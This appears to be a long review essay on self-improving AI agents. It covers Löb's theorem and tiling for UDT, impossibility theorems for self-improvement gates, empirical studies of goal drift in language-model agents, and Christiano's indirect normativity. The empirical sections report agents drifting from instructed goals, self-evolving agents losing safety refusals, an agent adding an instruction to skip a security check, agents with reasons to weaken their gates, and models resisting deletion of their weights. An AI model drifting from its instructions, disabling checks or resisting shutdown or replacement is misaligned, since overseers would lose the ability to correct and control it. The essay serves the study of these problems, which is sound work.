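1. The parent can't predict the successor's acts, since it would have to think just as fast to do so. It needs a general reason to trust them.
2. It can prove that the successor will do only what T proves to be safe.
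3. To approve the successor, it must also prove that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.
4. Löb's theorem blocks this step. If T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X. A system that trusted its own safety proofs in general would therefore prove every act safe, including disastrous ones.
5. The parent can still approve a successor with a weaker proof system, if T contains an axiom that whatever the weaker system proves is true.

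Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X is true". Adding the assumption that X is false gives a larger system, which can prove that T does not prove X. The larger system can therefore prove its own consistency, because adding "X is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves X. By Gödel's result, the larger system must be inconsistent, so T proves X.

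The approved successor faces the same obstacle, so it can approve only something weaker still. If the builders start with ordinary arithmetic and add 100 layers, each with an axiom that the layer below is sound, control can pass to a new successor 100 times. The last successor then has no layer left to use in approving another. More layers would only postpone the problem, and each successor would trust less mathematics than its parent even if it were far more intelligent.

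### Using probabilities instead

One attempted solution is to have the agent reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But new evidence can overturn a probability judgement, whereas a proof remains valid whatever the agent learns later. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the methods that partly solved the logical version of the problem don't carry over to agents that maximize expected utility.

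In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) followed up Armstrong's observation with theorems about UDT, which they present as preliminary sketches. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. A CDT agent fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

UDT as described so far, which chooses a whole policy at once, passes easily if the world is fair, meaning that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behavior. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it acts differently tomorrow, or it could pretend to rewire itself today and act in the new way tomorrow anyway. The two policies look identical from outside, so they have the same payoff, and the robot has no reason to prefer the real rewiring. However, a UDT agent of this kind works out all its future actions in a single calculation, so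 it never has to trust a successor whose choices it can't foresee.

An older version, UDT 1.0, chooses its response to each observation separately and is uncertain about its other responses. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again after learning that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability r, red is worth 5r and green is worth 10(1 − r), so it presses red if r is above two thirds. It would therefore have a reason to turn itself into the policy-choosing version.

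Demski and colleagues proved that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself under five assumptions:

- Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, and it can't force further modifications.
- Making the modification is worth the same as an outwardly identical act would be if the agent were going to give the new response anyway.
- The agent knows that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, though not what it will choose.
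- The agent is certain that its best response to one observation, considered alone, is also part of the best pair of responses.
- It values "whatever choice turns out to be best" at least as highly as the choice that is in fact best.

Demski and colleagues think the last assumption is too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A real agent has to estimate this and may be wrong.

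Another difficulty is that a limited agent's beliefs may be almost arbitrary before it has done much thinking, yet a UDT agent judges everything by those starting beliefs. Demski and colleagues hope to show that a good version of UDT would act on later insights unless it had a reason not to. They illustrate this with a predictor who demands $10 if a biased coin lands heads, and pays $100 on tails to an agent that would have paid on heads. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw. Nobody has yet worked out how to extend this from learning by watching coins to learning by thinking for longer.

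*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the theorem, weakens the last assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its future best choice by at most ε, it expects a modification to be better by at most ε. Errors in the other steps add to this bound. Under further assumptions, an agent that learns over many rounds can make the average error shrink to zero. One of those assumptions is that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another. The paper proposes dropping this assumption by either accepting a policy that falls short of the best or requiring the agent to explore its environment.

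An agent's average error can approach zero in the long run even if it keeps making rare, serious mistakes forever. For example, an agent that made a serious error in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make only seven in the first million rounds. But one of those seven could be an irreversible rewrite. Exploration is also risky, because an agent that tries giving in to a blackmailer may not get to try again.

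In more recent work, Demski looks for a better theorem by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) traces the idea to a talk at a conference on agent foundations, after which Scott Garrabrant became enthusiastic about it. Before working out the details, Demski felt strongly that some kind of proof should exist.

Even a perfect tiling theorem for UDT would show only that a UDT agent, judging by UDT, has no reason to switch to another decision theory. It wouldn't show whether a CDT agent should adopt UDT.

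### Whether useful changes need a proof

Many people doubt that self-improving agents need any of this. People predict one another fairly well without formal proofs. Engineers verify complicated programs, even though no method works for every program, because they write them to be easy to check. One critic with experience in program verification pointed out that an AI could do the same. It could group the possible states of the world into a finite number of categories, write a new decision procedure in terms of them, and check every transition. This would exclude some good changes but might leave plenty of others.

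A researcher who worked on the Löbian obstacle replied with a thought experiment in which the critic's mind is copied into a computer and the copy tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. If the copy relied on careful human reasoning, it would probably either lose its values or stop long before the end because it couldn't be confident enough in each step. The first AI can check the next version's code in detail, but it can't do this for the millionth version, which much smarter systems will have designed. It has to rely on an argument that each version will reason correctly about the next, and that kind of argument runs into Löb's theorem.

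The reply is persuasive for an AI that intends to rewrite itself billions of times, but less so for one that only wants to replace its decision theory, perhaps once or twice. Such an AI could accept a one-in-a-million risk and take years to examine the candidate. But it would still need a standard for judging whether the candidate was better, and verification engineers usually get that standard from a specification somebody else has written.

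### What no automatic test can do

Even with an exact standard, no automatic test can be right about every possible successor. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A *gate* is a program that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement. No gate can accept every replacement that scores higher than the current program and reject all the others.

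The proof constructs a replacement that defeats any given gate. The current program scores 0. The replacement runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

| Gate's verdict on the replacement | Replacement's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| accept | 0 | the gate has accepted something no better |
| reject | 1 | the gate has rejected a real improvement |

By a classical theorem, a program can refer to its own code in this way. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and takes at least two comparable values. It also rules out a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and a randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time. The bad replacement still exists if the gate is kept secret, although it is harder to construct.

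Either half of the guarantee is easy to get alone. For example, a gate that rejects every replacement never accepts a bad one. The Gödel machine is a more useful cautious gate, which accepts only rewrites it can prove useful. Moser and colleagues showed that, for the score they used, any gate that relies on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list everything such a gate will ever accept, but no computer can list all the real improvements, because that would require confirming that certain programs never stop. Schmidhuber has argued that if the machine can't prove any rewrite useful, people won't find a useful one either. That seems right only for people who insist on a proof from the same axioms. Others might add an axiom or adopt a good rewrite on weaker evidence.

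These are worst-case results, and a gate can avoid them by setting limits. If it runs each of a finite number of proposals for at most a fixed number of steps, it can find an improvement in the time-limited score whenever the list contains one. The trick of running the gate no longer works, because the gate takes longer than the time allowed. But the time-limited score may not measure what the designers care about. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs in which each version solves one more task quickly, and gives up on some slow but correct work to do so. With ten tasks, the scores are:

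| Version | Solved within the time limit | Solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update, even though each one makes the program worse. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. A decision procedure could get worse in the same way if it became faster at everyday choices by dropping the slow reasoning it needs to deal with predictors and blackmailers.

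Moser and colleagues assume that a correct score exists, even if no program can compute it. People disagree about which score is correct for decision theories. If a predictor has already scanned an agent, a Son-of-CDT successor scores $1,000 more than an LDT successor by CDT's calculation, but agents that install Son-of-CDT win far less on average. A gate that applied CDT's score without error would replace LDT with Son-of-CDT, and a gate that used average winnings would do the reverse. Making either gate more accurate wouldn't help the agent choose between them. The theorems don't restrict a gate that consults a person, but the person would also have to choose a score.

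### Improvements that destroy the ability to learn

An agent might try to learn from experience which decision theory is better. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when an agent that modifies itself can still learn from data. The paper's agent, a short-sighted variant of the Gödel machine, makes a change whenever it can prove from its limited evidence that the change raises its utility immediately.

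The agent can become too flexible. Suppose it sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree 9, it can match any labels on ten different points, even labels chosen by tossing coins. A perfect fit to ten examples then gives it no reason to expect to classify an eleventh correctly. The *VC dimension* of a family of rules measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree up to d, it is d + 1. If the agent raises the degree whenever that seems to help, the VC dimension can grow without limit.

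Wang and colleagues assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source, that the loss on each is between 0 and 1, and that only one part of the agent changes at a time. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, whatever the source of the data, enough examples will very probably bring the agent close to the best rule in the set. An agent that loses the guarantee may still do well on the data it actually meets. They also prove that an agent will lose the guarantee if its utility function directly rewards flexibility and it can always become more flexible without fitting the evidence less well.

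One proposed rule accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The change must reduce the error on separate test examples by a margin that allows for chance, and the new rules must stay within a family of limited flexibility that the designers fixed in advance. For example, if the test could be off by 0.02 and each change should reduce the true error by at least 0.01, the measured error must fall by at least 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05. With high probability, every accepted change is then a real improvement. If the agent starts with an error of 0.30 and the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10, it can make at most 20 changes.

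Choosing a decision theory breaks the assumptions behind this result. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the boxes according to the agent's policy, so the data change when the agent does. The agent could instead learn from human verdicts on test cases, but philosophers disagree about many of those verdicts. They also pick cases because they are difficult, not because an AI is likely to meet them. If they agreed on only 20 verdicts, a very flexible agent could memorize them as 20 exceptions and leave the rest of its decision-making unchanged. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a related danger, in which an agent gives human corrections less and less weight relative to task rewards while seeming as competent as ever.

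The guarantee also requires the agent to leave the gates alone, or change them only in ways that keep its flexibility limited. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may have a reason to weaken a gate that obstructs it, and that a second gate to protect the first would need protection too. They don't claim to have solved this problem. It is especially awkward for decision theory, because an agent that judges its successors by expected utility is using its decision theory as the gate. Builders could add a separate gate that the agent can't change, but they would have to decide in advance what counts as a better decision theory.

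## Goal drift measured in language-model agents

Unlike the agents in the theorems, most AI agents now in use have no utility function and no rule for choosing successors. Each one is a large language model, a neural network trained on text, inside a program that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Its goals come partly from its training and partly from instructions in ordinary language, usually in a *system prompt* that the model reads before anything else. With no utility function to check, researchers have to infer drift from what an agent does or writes.

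Four parts of a language-model agent can change. Its *context* is the text it is processing, which grows with every step but normally disappears when the run ends, so a longer context isn't self-modification. Its *memory* holds notes it carries from one task to the next. Its *scaffolding* is the surrounding program, including its standing instructions, its tools and the order in which it works. Its *weights* are the billions of numbers in the neural network, which change only through further training. Changes to memory, scaffolding or weights can last, and they are the closest these agents come to installing a successor.

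### Drift within one run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent, in its system prompt, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 quarters, they sent the agent news articles and emails favouring the other goal, but never told it to switch. They used 20 random seeds and compared each run with a baseline run without this pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its available money into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

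With a system prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. A prompt that called this the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. The agents drifted more if they first had to pursue the other goal as a temporary step. After 16 steps of pursuing profits, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when it should have gone back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, though in the hardest runs it didn't sell quite all of the wrong stocks.

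To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so a long context was not enough to cause it. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

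This looks more like distraction than a change of goals. The original instruction was in the context the whole time, and a fresh run would have returned the agent to its starting state.

Drift of this kind could continue after a run ends if another agent takes over the work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models and ten seeds. Working alone under pressure, the newer models kept almost perfectly to their goal for 30 steps. The researchers then gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash went on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version with a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 did so. Other models invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks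 that GPT-4o mini had bought.

Some of this may have been misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt spelled out that money already invested was part of its budget. In a second simulation, run with five seeds, agents decided the order in which an emergency room saw patients, and most models recovered completely. All the takeovers in the first fund test continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the test can't measure how often agents inherit drift.

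Even so, these takeovers are more relevant to self-modification than drift within one agent's run is. In the theoretical work, the danger was that an agent would choose a bad successor. In these takeovers, the successor was the better agent, but it adopted its predecessor's mistake by reading the record.

An instruction may also conflict with what a model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models programming tasks and an instruction that favoured one value over another. They ran each condition ten times, with and without material in the agent's environment that argued for the opposite value. The agents were generally more likely to abandon instructions that went against security or privacy than instructions that protected those values, and violations tended to increase during a run. Exceptions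 included one model that gave up privacy under pressure.

An agent that drifts from an instruction may therefore be returning to values it learned in training. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the builders wanted the instruction or the trained values to take priority. An agent with a single utility function would not have this ambiguity.

### Revising answers and instructions

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to limit drift while a model repeatedly improved its own work. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revised its answers for up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks, divided equally among programming, mathematics and truthfulness. The system calculated a *Goal Drift Index* from changes in the output's meaning, statistical properties, format and vocabulary, in descending order of weight. It stopped work on a task if the index rose above 0.44 or the model seemed too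 likely to undo its earlier progress.

| Tasks (63 of each) | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The low drift scores are less reassuring than they look. The system stopped any task that crossed the threshold, and the main experiments had the safeguards switched on, so they don't show how much drift the safeguards prevented. The index also rises when an answer changes for the better. The paper contradicts itself on how many tasks reached a stable answer within 20 cycles, giving 91.5 per cent in one place and 27.5 per cent in another. (The count it reports, 173 of 189, matches the higher figure.)

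The cycles revised answers to individual tasks, which is more like redrafting an essay than building a successor. The truthfulness results are still a warning, because quality barely improved there and 91 of the 170 violations were fabrications.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), models rewrote their own system prompts, so the changes they adopted carried over to later rounds. Six models each started with an empty prompt, wrote a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that they were finished. Stroganov ran each model nine times. In a third of the runs the model had no assigned goal, in a third it was supposed to make itself happier, and in a third it was supposed to make itself better by its own definition. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds, but one continued for 101.

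For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs. A search of all 134 prompts the models wrote without an assigned goal found no words about domination, deception or power-seeking. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped the words for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version of its prompt had included. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

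This is real self-modification over many versions, but it is weak evidence about whether goals would survive deeper changes. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved. The models also couldn't change their weights, where most of their values probably come from. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without having them rewrite anything, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's.

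The study is more informative about how models choose successors. In a blind test, a judge compared answers written under the old and new prompts, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The judge was the model itself, using its old prompt:

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
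| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 often adopted prompts that were worse by its own earlier standard, though the samples are small. The theoretical bounds on agents that choose successors imperfectly are based on this kind of error. The models had little chance of noticing it, since in 631 notes explaining their decisions they never mentioned that a difference between two versions might be due to chance.

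### Memory, tools and workflow

A *self-evolving* agent stores what it learns from its tasks and uses it in later ones. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared the safety of such agents before and after they changed. In one test, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and wrote down strategies that had helped. In another, an automated search spent 20 rounds looking for a better sequence of steps for programming tasks. The researchers then asked both systems for harmful code:

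| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Harmful request succeeded, before | Harmful request succeeded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow, which wrote three answers and combined them, looked harmless, but it tended to favour detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could also be the most dangerous. The memory test compared the agent with one that had no notes at all, so some of the loss might come from having any text about fixing code in the context, whatever the agent had learned. Telling the agent to treat its notes only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

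A simulated customer-service agent went wrong more suddenly. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. This agent failed because it learned one bad lesson and kept it, whereas an imperfect agent in the theoretical model can collapse suddenly because it discounts distant losses.

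*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of agents with and without updates. Its agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, health records and finances. Each agent first did ordinary tasks during which it could update its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched updating off and gave it new tasks, all of which it could complete safely. An identical agent that had never updated itself did the same tasks. The researchers tested three recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

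The updated agents completed 47.2 per cent of 720 test tasks, against 35.7 per cent for the agents without updates. But the updated agents also failed on safety in 316 of them, while the others never did. For example, one agent built a tool that removed sensitive details from documents only if the user asked, when the tool should have removed them by default.

The figure of 316 failures against none exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for tasks that the agent without updates would pass and the updated one would fail. Across all the task versions the search tried, the updated agent failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the agent without updates failed 833 of 3,435 (24 per cent). These tasks still came from a search for failures, so the comparison doesn't measure how often updates cause harm in normal use. It does show that ordinary feedback, without any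 attack, can lead an agent to make lasting changes that cause harm later.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that existing studies don't establish how common such drift is without an attacker. To find out, researchers would need to let agents update themselves on ordinary tasks, repeat a fixed set of safety tests, and record both the updates the system kept and those it rejected. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially well-behaved models quickly moved towards unaligned behaviour when breaking the rules repeatedly earned them high rewards, but this doesn't show how often agents drift when misbehaviour isn't rewarded.

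Some systems can also edit the procedure that produces their updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which someone had tampered with the tasks used to evaluate one of these systems. The system responded by giving its working agent a permanent instruction to skip a security check on websites. The criteria for judging updates can shift too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that if a system revises its evaluator using outputs the evaluator selected earlier, blind spots may grow with each round.

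### Rewriting code and weights

The case for letting an AI repair its own decision theory assumes that the AI can look at a failure and fix the cause. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this assumption using the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system is named after Schmidhuber's design but relies on tests instead of proofs. It picks one of an agent's failures at random, a language model studies the failure and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent makes the change.

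The changes fixed the failures that prompted them no more often than they fixed the agent's other failures, which suggests they weren't effectively aimed. Of 145 changes, 12 fixed the failure that prompted them, and about 16 would have done so by chance. A typical change in the main run fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The system still reached a score of 50 per cent on its benchmark, but in simulations by He, keeping the best results of undirected changes was enough to explain this.

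The proposals were supposed to be general improvements, which may be why they didn't fix the specific failure. In a separate experiment with the small model Qwen3-4B, feedback about a specific failure raised the chance of fixing it by 20 percentage points compared with feedback about a similar failure. So models can make targeted repairs, but a self-improving system can also raise its score without understanding its own flaws. Relying on a score would be a poor way to repair a decision theory, because people don't agree on how to score one.

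Changing a model's weights comes closest to creating a new agent. Shao and colleagues tested language models that had trained on problems they set for themselves, and found that safety scores had fallen in every model. In two small models tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's score only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

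This is stronger evidence of drift across self-modification than the fund simulations provide, because the altered model carries the loss into every later task. But the models didn't choose their successors in the way the theorems describe. People designed the training process, which rewarded solving problems and didn't test whether the new version would still refuse harmful requests. This resembles what can happen to Everitt's ignorant agent, which may damage itself because it doesn't consider how a modification will affect its later behaviour. The result doesn't show that an agent that did consider those effects would drift.

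A model's view of what it is may affect what it would try to preserve. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to. Different versions learned that they were their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The statements expressed no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then presented written scenarios in which someone proposed to delete or replace one of these things, and took 64 samples for each scenario and version.

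On average, versions that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Versions that identified with their goal rejected its replacement only 8 points more often. Those that identified with their model family became at least 17 points less likely to object to a new goal. Models that could regard other systems as themselves tended to build a successor as their own continuation when given control over it.

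The models made these choices in hypothetical scenarios and might act differently with real control over a successor. But the choices complicate Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals. A language model might work hard to preserve its weights or its model family and still let its goals change.

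## Tying the answer to human judgement

Tests and proofs can't settle which decision theory an AI should use, because somebody first has to decide what they should establish. Builders could leave that decision to people's considered judgement by defining the right decision theory as the one people would settle on after thinking about it for long enough. The AI would then have to estimate which theory that is.

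The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for methods in which builders describe how to find out what is good instead of describing it directly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, favours a method of this kind. In a comment on Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, he agrees that a self-improving AI won't automatically correct its decision theory or its prior probabilities. Builders could work out the right settings and install them, but he thinks it looks significantly more promising to build a system that wants to defer to human judgements, real or hypothetical. Such a system might drop its interim decision theory in favour of the one people would endorse.

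### Rating acts instead of worlds

Christiano sets out the idea in *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital. It has four steps:

1. A utility function U over possible worlds probably describes what a person wants, but nobody knows how to write it down. Christiano therefore defines U(w) as how good he would judge world w to be after an idealized process of reflection.
2. A powerful AI could take the act a with the highest expected utility, E[U(w) | do(a)], where do(a) means "supposing that the AI does a".
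3. This formula contains the whole dispute between decision theories. CDT, EDT and LDT each read do(a) differently, and the builders would have to choose one reading.
4. Christiano therefore defines a second function, U′(a), as how good he would judge the act a to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI takes the act with the highest E[U′(a)].

The new formula does not contain do(a). The AI estimates the verdict that people reach on each act, and those people have to decide what it means to suppose that the AI acts differently. Their decision theory becomes another fact that the AI is unsure about.

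Christiano admits this feels like a bit of a cheat. The AI still needs a practical way to work out what its actions will lead to, and redefining the goal doesn't provide one. But it may let the builders avoid committing to one philosophical definition before they understand the subject.

Acts may also be easier to judge than entire possible futures. To evaluate a future, people might have to think for so long that they became very different from who they are now. To judge an act, they need to understand its consequences, but they only have to be as wise as the AI, because a wiser verdict that the AI couldn't predict wouldn't help it choose. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) had earlier outlined a precisely specified goal of this general kind. He thought the goal would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to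 the problem of controlling AI.

### An AI that is unsure of the verdict

Suppose an AI of this kind faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 times out of 100. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that people would settle on LDT and a 30 per cent chance that they would settle on CDT. Suppose also that they would rate each act in dollars, using whichever theory they had settled on:

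| People would settle on | Probability | Rating of one box minus rating of both |
|---|---|---|
| LDT | 0.7 | $979,000 |
| CDT | 0.3 | −$1,000 |

The expected difference is 0.7 × $979,000 − 0.3 × $1,000 = $685,000, so the AI takes one box, and would do so unless it gave LDT a probability below about 0.1 per cent. Even an AI that was 99 per cent sure people would endorse two-boxing would take one box, because one-boxing is better by $979,000 according to LDT's supporters, while two-boxing is better by only $1,000 according to its opponents.

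That might be sensible hedging in Newcomb's problem, but on an unlimited scale it would also make the agent vulnerable to Pascal's mugging if there were any chance that people would endorse unbounded utility. *Approval directed agents*, another of Christiano's essays on Arbital, uses a scale from 0 to 1 instead. Its agent, Arthur, takes the action that an overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly if he considered it at length.

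Hugh could give the best act a 1 and everything else a 0. Arthur would then follow whichever theory he thought Hugh was most likely to endorse, and a mugger's promises would not give more weight to a theory that Arthur considered improbable. But these ratings leave out the stakes. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Crossing has a 99 per cent chance of being the best act, so Arthur drives across.

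Christiano suggests that Hugh should approve of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, and should also rate a disastrous crossing far below an unnecessary detour. Suppose a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0 and a detour gets 0.995. With a 1% chance of collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. Hugh's ratings can therefore reflect the stakes, but because they must stay between 0 and 1, they work much like a utility ceiling. Somebody still has to decide how to fit very large stakes onto the scale.

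Being unsure of the verdict can also make the AI cautious about permanent changes. Suppose it could rewrite itself now to follow LDT forever. People would rate this at 10 if they turned out to favour LDT and at −100 if they didn't, and they would rate waiting at 0. With the same 70 per cent chance that they favour LDT, rewriting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so the AI waits. A CDT agent has no comparable reason to wait before installing Son-of-CDT, because it doesn't doubt the standard it is using.

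### Deciding before the answer is known

The AI has to act before people have finished reflecting, and perhaps before they have started. Bostrom considered this problem in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought builders had a better chance of specifying a decision theory directly than of specifying an AI's final values, but still saw a substantial risk of error. People had only recently discovered many of the cases where the most popular theories fail, so there could be others that nobody had noticed. A flawed theory might lead to an existential catastrophe, for example by leaving the AI open to extortion by other civilizations whose existence it had only inferred.

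Bostrom therefore considered telling the AI to use D, the decision theory that people would have wanted it to use after long thought. Until the AI knows what D is, it needs an interim theory, D′, to govern the search. D′ could be a mixture of the AI's current hypotheses about D, weighted by their probabilities, as in the Newcomb example. Bostrom noted that nobody knew a fully general way to do this, and worried that the AI might do something irreversible during the search, such as committing itself to a bad theory.

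His other suggestion was to start the AI with a simplified but dependable theory that ignores esoteric considerations, even ones that may turn out to be legitimate. The AI would switch to the better theory once certain conditions were met. Bostrom called it an open question whether this could work. One difficulty is that the AI must not use the simple theory to decide whether to switch. If that theory were CDT, the AI would reject LDT and install Son-of-CDT, so the builders would have to make the switch a fixed part of the design.

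Soares and Fallenstein discuss the indirect approach as a fallback in case nobody can formalize good decision-making in time. They object that people must first trust the system to decide well enough to work out what they would have wanted, and they doubt that current decision theory is good enough even for that. A builder who was content to start with CDT would still have to specify which part of the physical machine counts as the agent's action, and how to handle the machine being made of transistors that can break or overheat. The approach might change which problems researchers work on, but they would still need to study decision theory.

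How serious this is depends on what happens during the search. To find out what people would conclude, an AI mostly has to read, ask questions and build models of how people reason. The competing decision theories give nearly the same advice about such work, so a fairly poor theory might be enough, but not if the AI encountered a blackmailer or a rival that could predict it before the search was finished.

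The AI might also predict people wrongly. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that a system learning to predict human judgements might generalize that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, for some notion of utility and of what would happen otherwise. If its notions differed slightly from theirs, it might kill its users or do something else irreversible because it rated that act best. Examples of everyday choices would do little to prevent this, since they seldom show which decision theory a person would endorse. An AI that remained unsure could ask, but one that was confident in the wrong theory would see no need to. Christiano therefore wants Hugh to require Arthur to consult him in some high-stakes situations even when Arthur knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when he only thinks he knows.

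Christiano's main doubt is about the internal structure of advanced AI. A superintelligent system will have to decide what to think about and for how long, and its designers may find that it works best if its parts pursue goals of their own. It probably won't list its possible acts, calculate E[U(w) | do(a)] for each and pick the best. Maximizing expected utility might still be a useful principle for organizing such a system, and he is unsure whether maximizing E[U′(a)] could replace it. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though a weaker and subtler one than people often assume, and he still thinks people may be able to delegate the subject to an AI.

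*Approval directed agents* offers a partial answer. Arthur's internal decisions could also depend on Hugh's approval, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Not every decision can work this way, because checking for Hugh's approval itself takes many small steps. At the lowest level, Arthur would have to follow simple rules that a programmer chose or the system learned. A program that pursues goals is built from such rules too, so Christiano doesn't regard this as a weakness specific to approval.

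### Whether trusting the agent is enough

Christiano has also defended leaving the choice of a successor to the AI. He replied to Garrabrant's objection about "son of X" that this decision needs no special treatment, because people who trust X's other decisions should trust this one too, and if they don't trust X, they are in trouble anyway.

This would be convincing if people either trusted an agent completely or not at all. But a builder could reasonably trust a CDT agent to manage a factory and not to choose its successor. CDT and its rivals give the same answer for nearly every decision in the factory, but choosing a successor is one of the few decisions on which they differ. That choice also affects every later decision. Christiano's reply works better for an agent that maximizes E[U′(a)], because such an agent would choose its successor by estimating what people would say about it.

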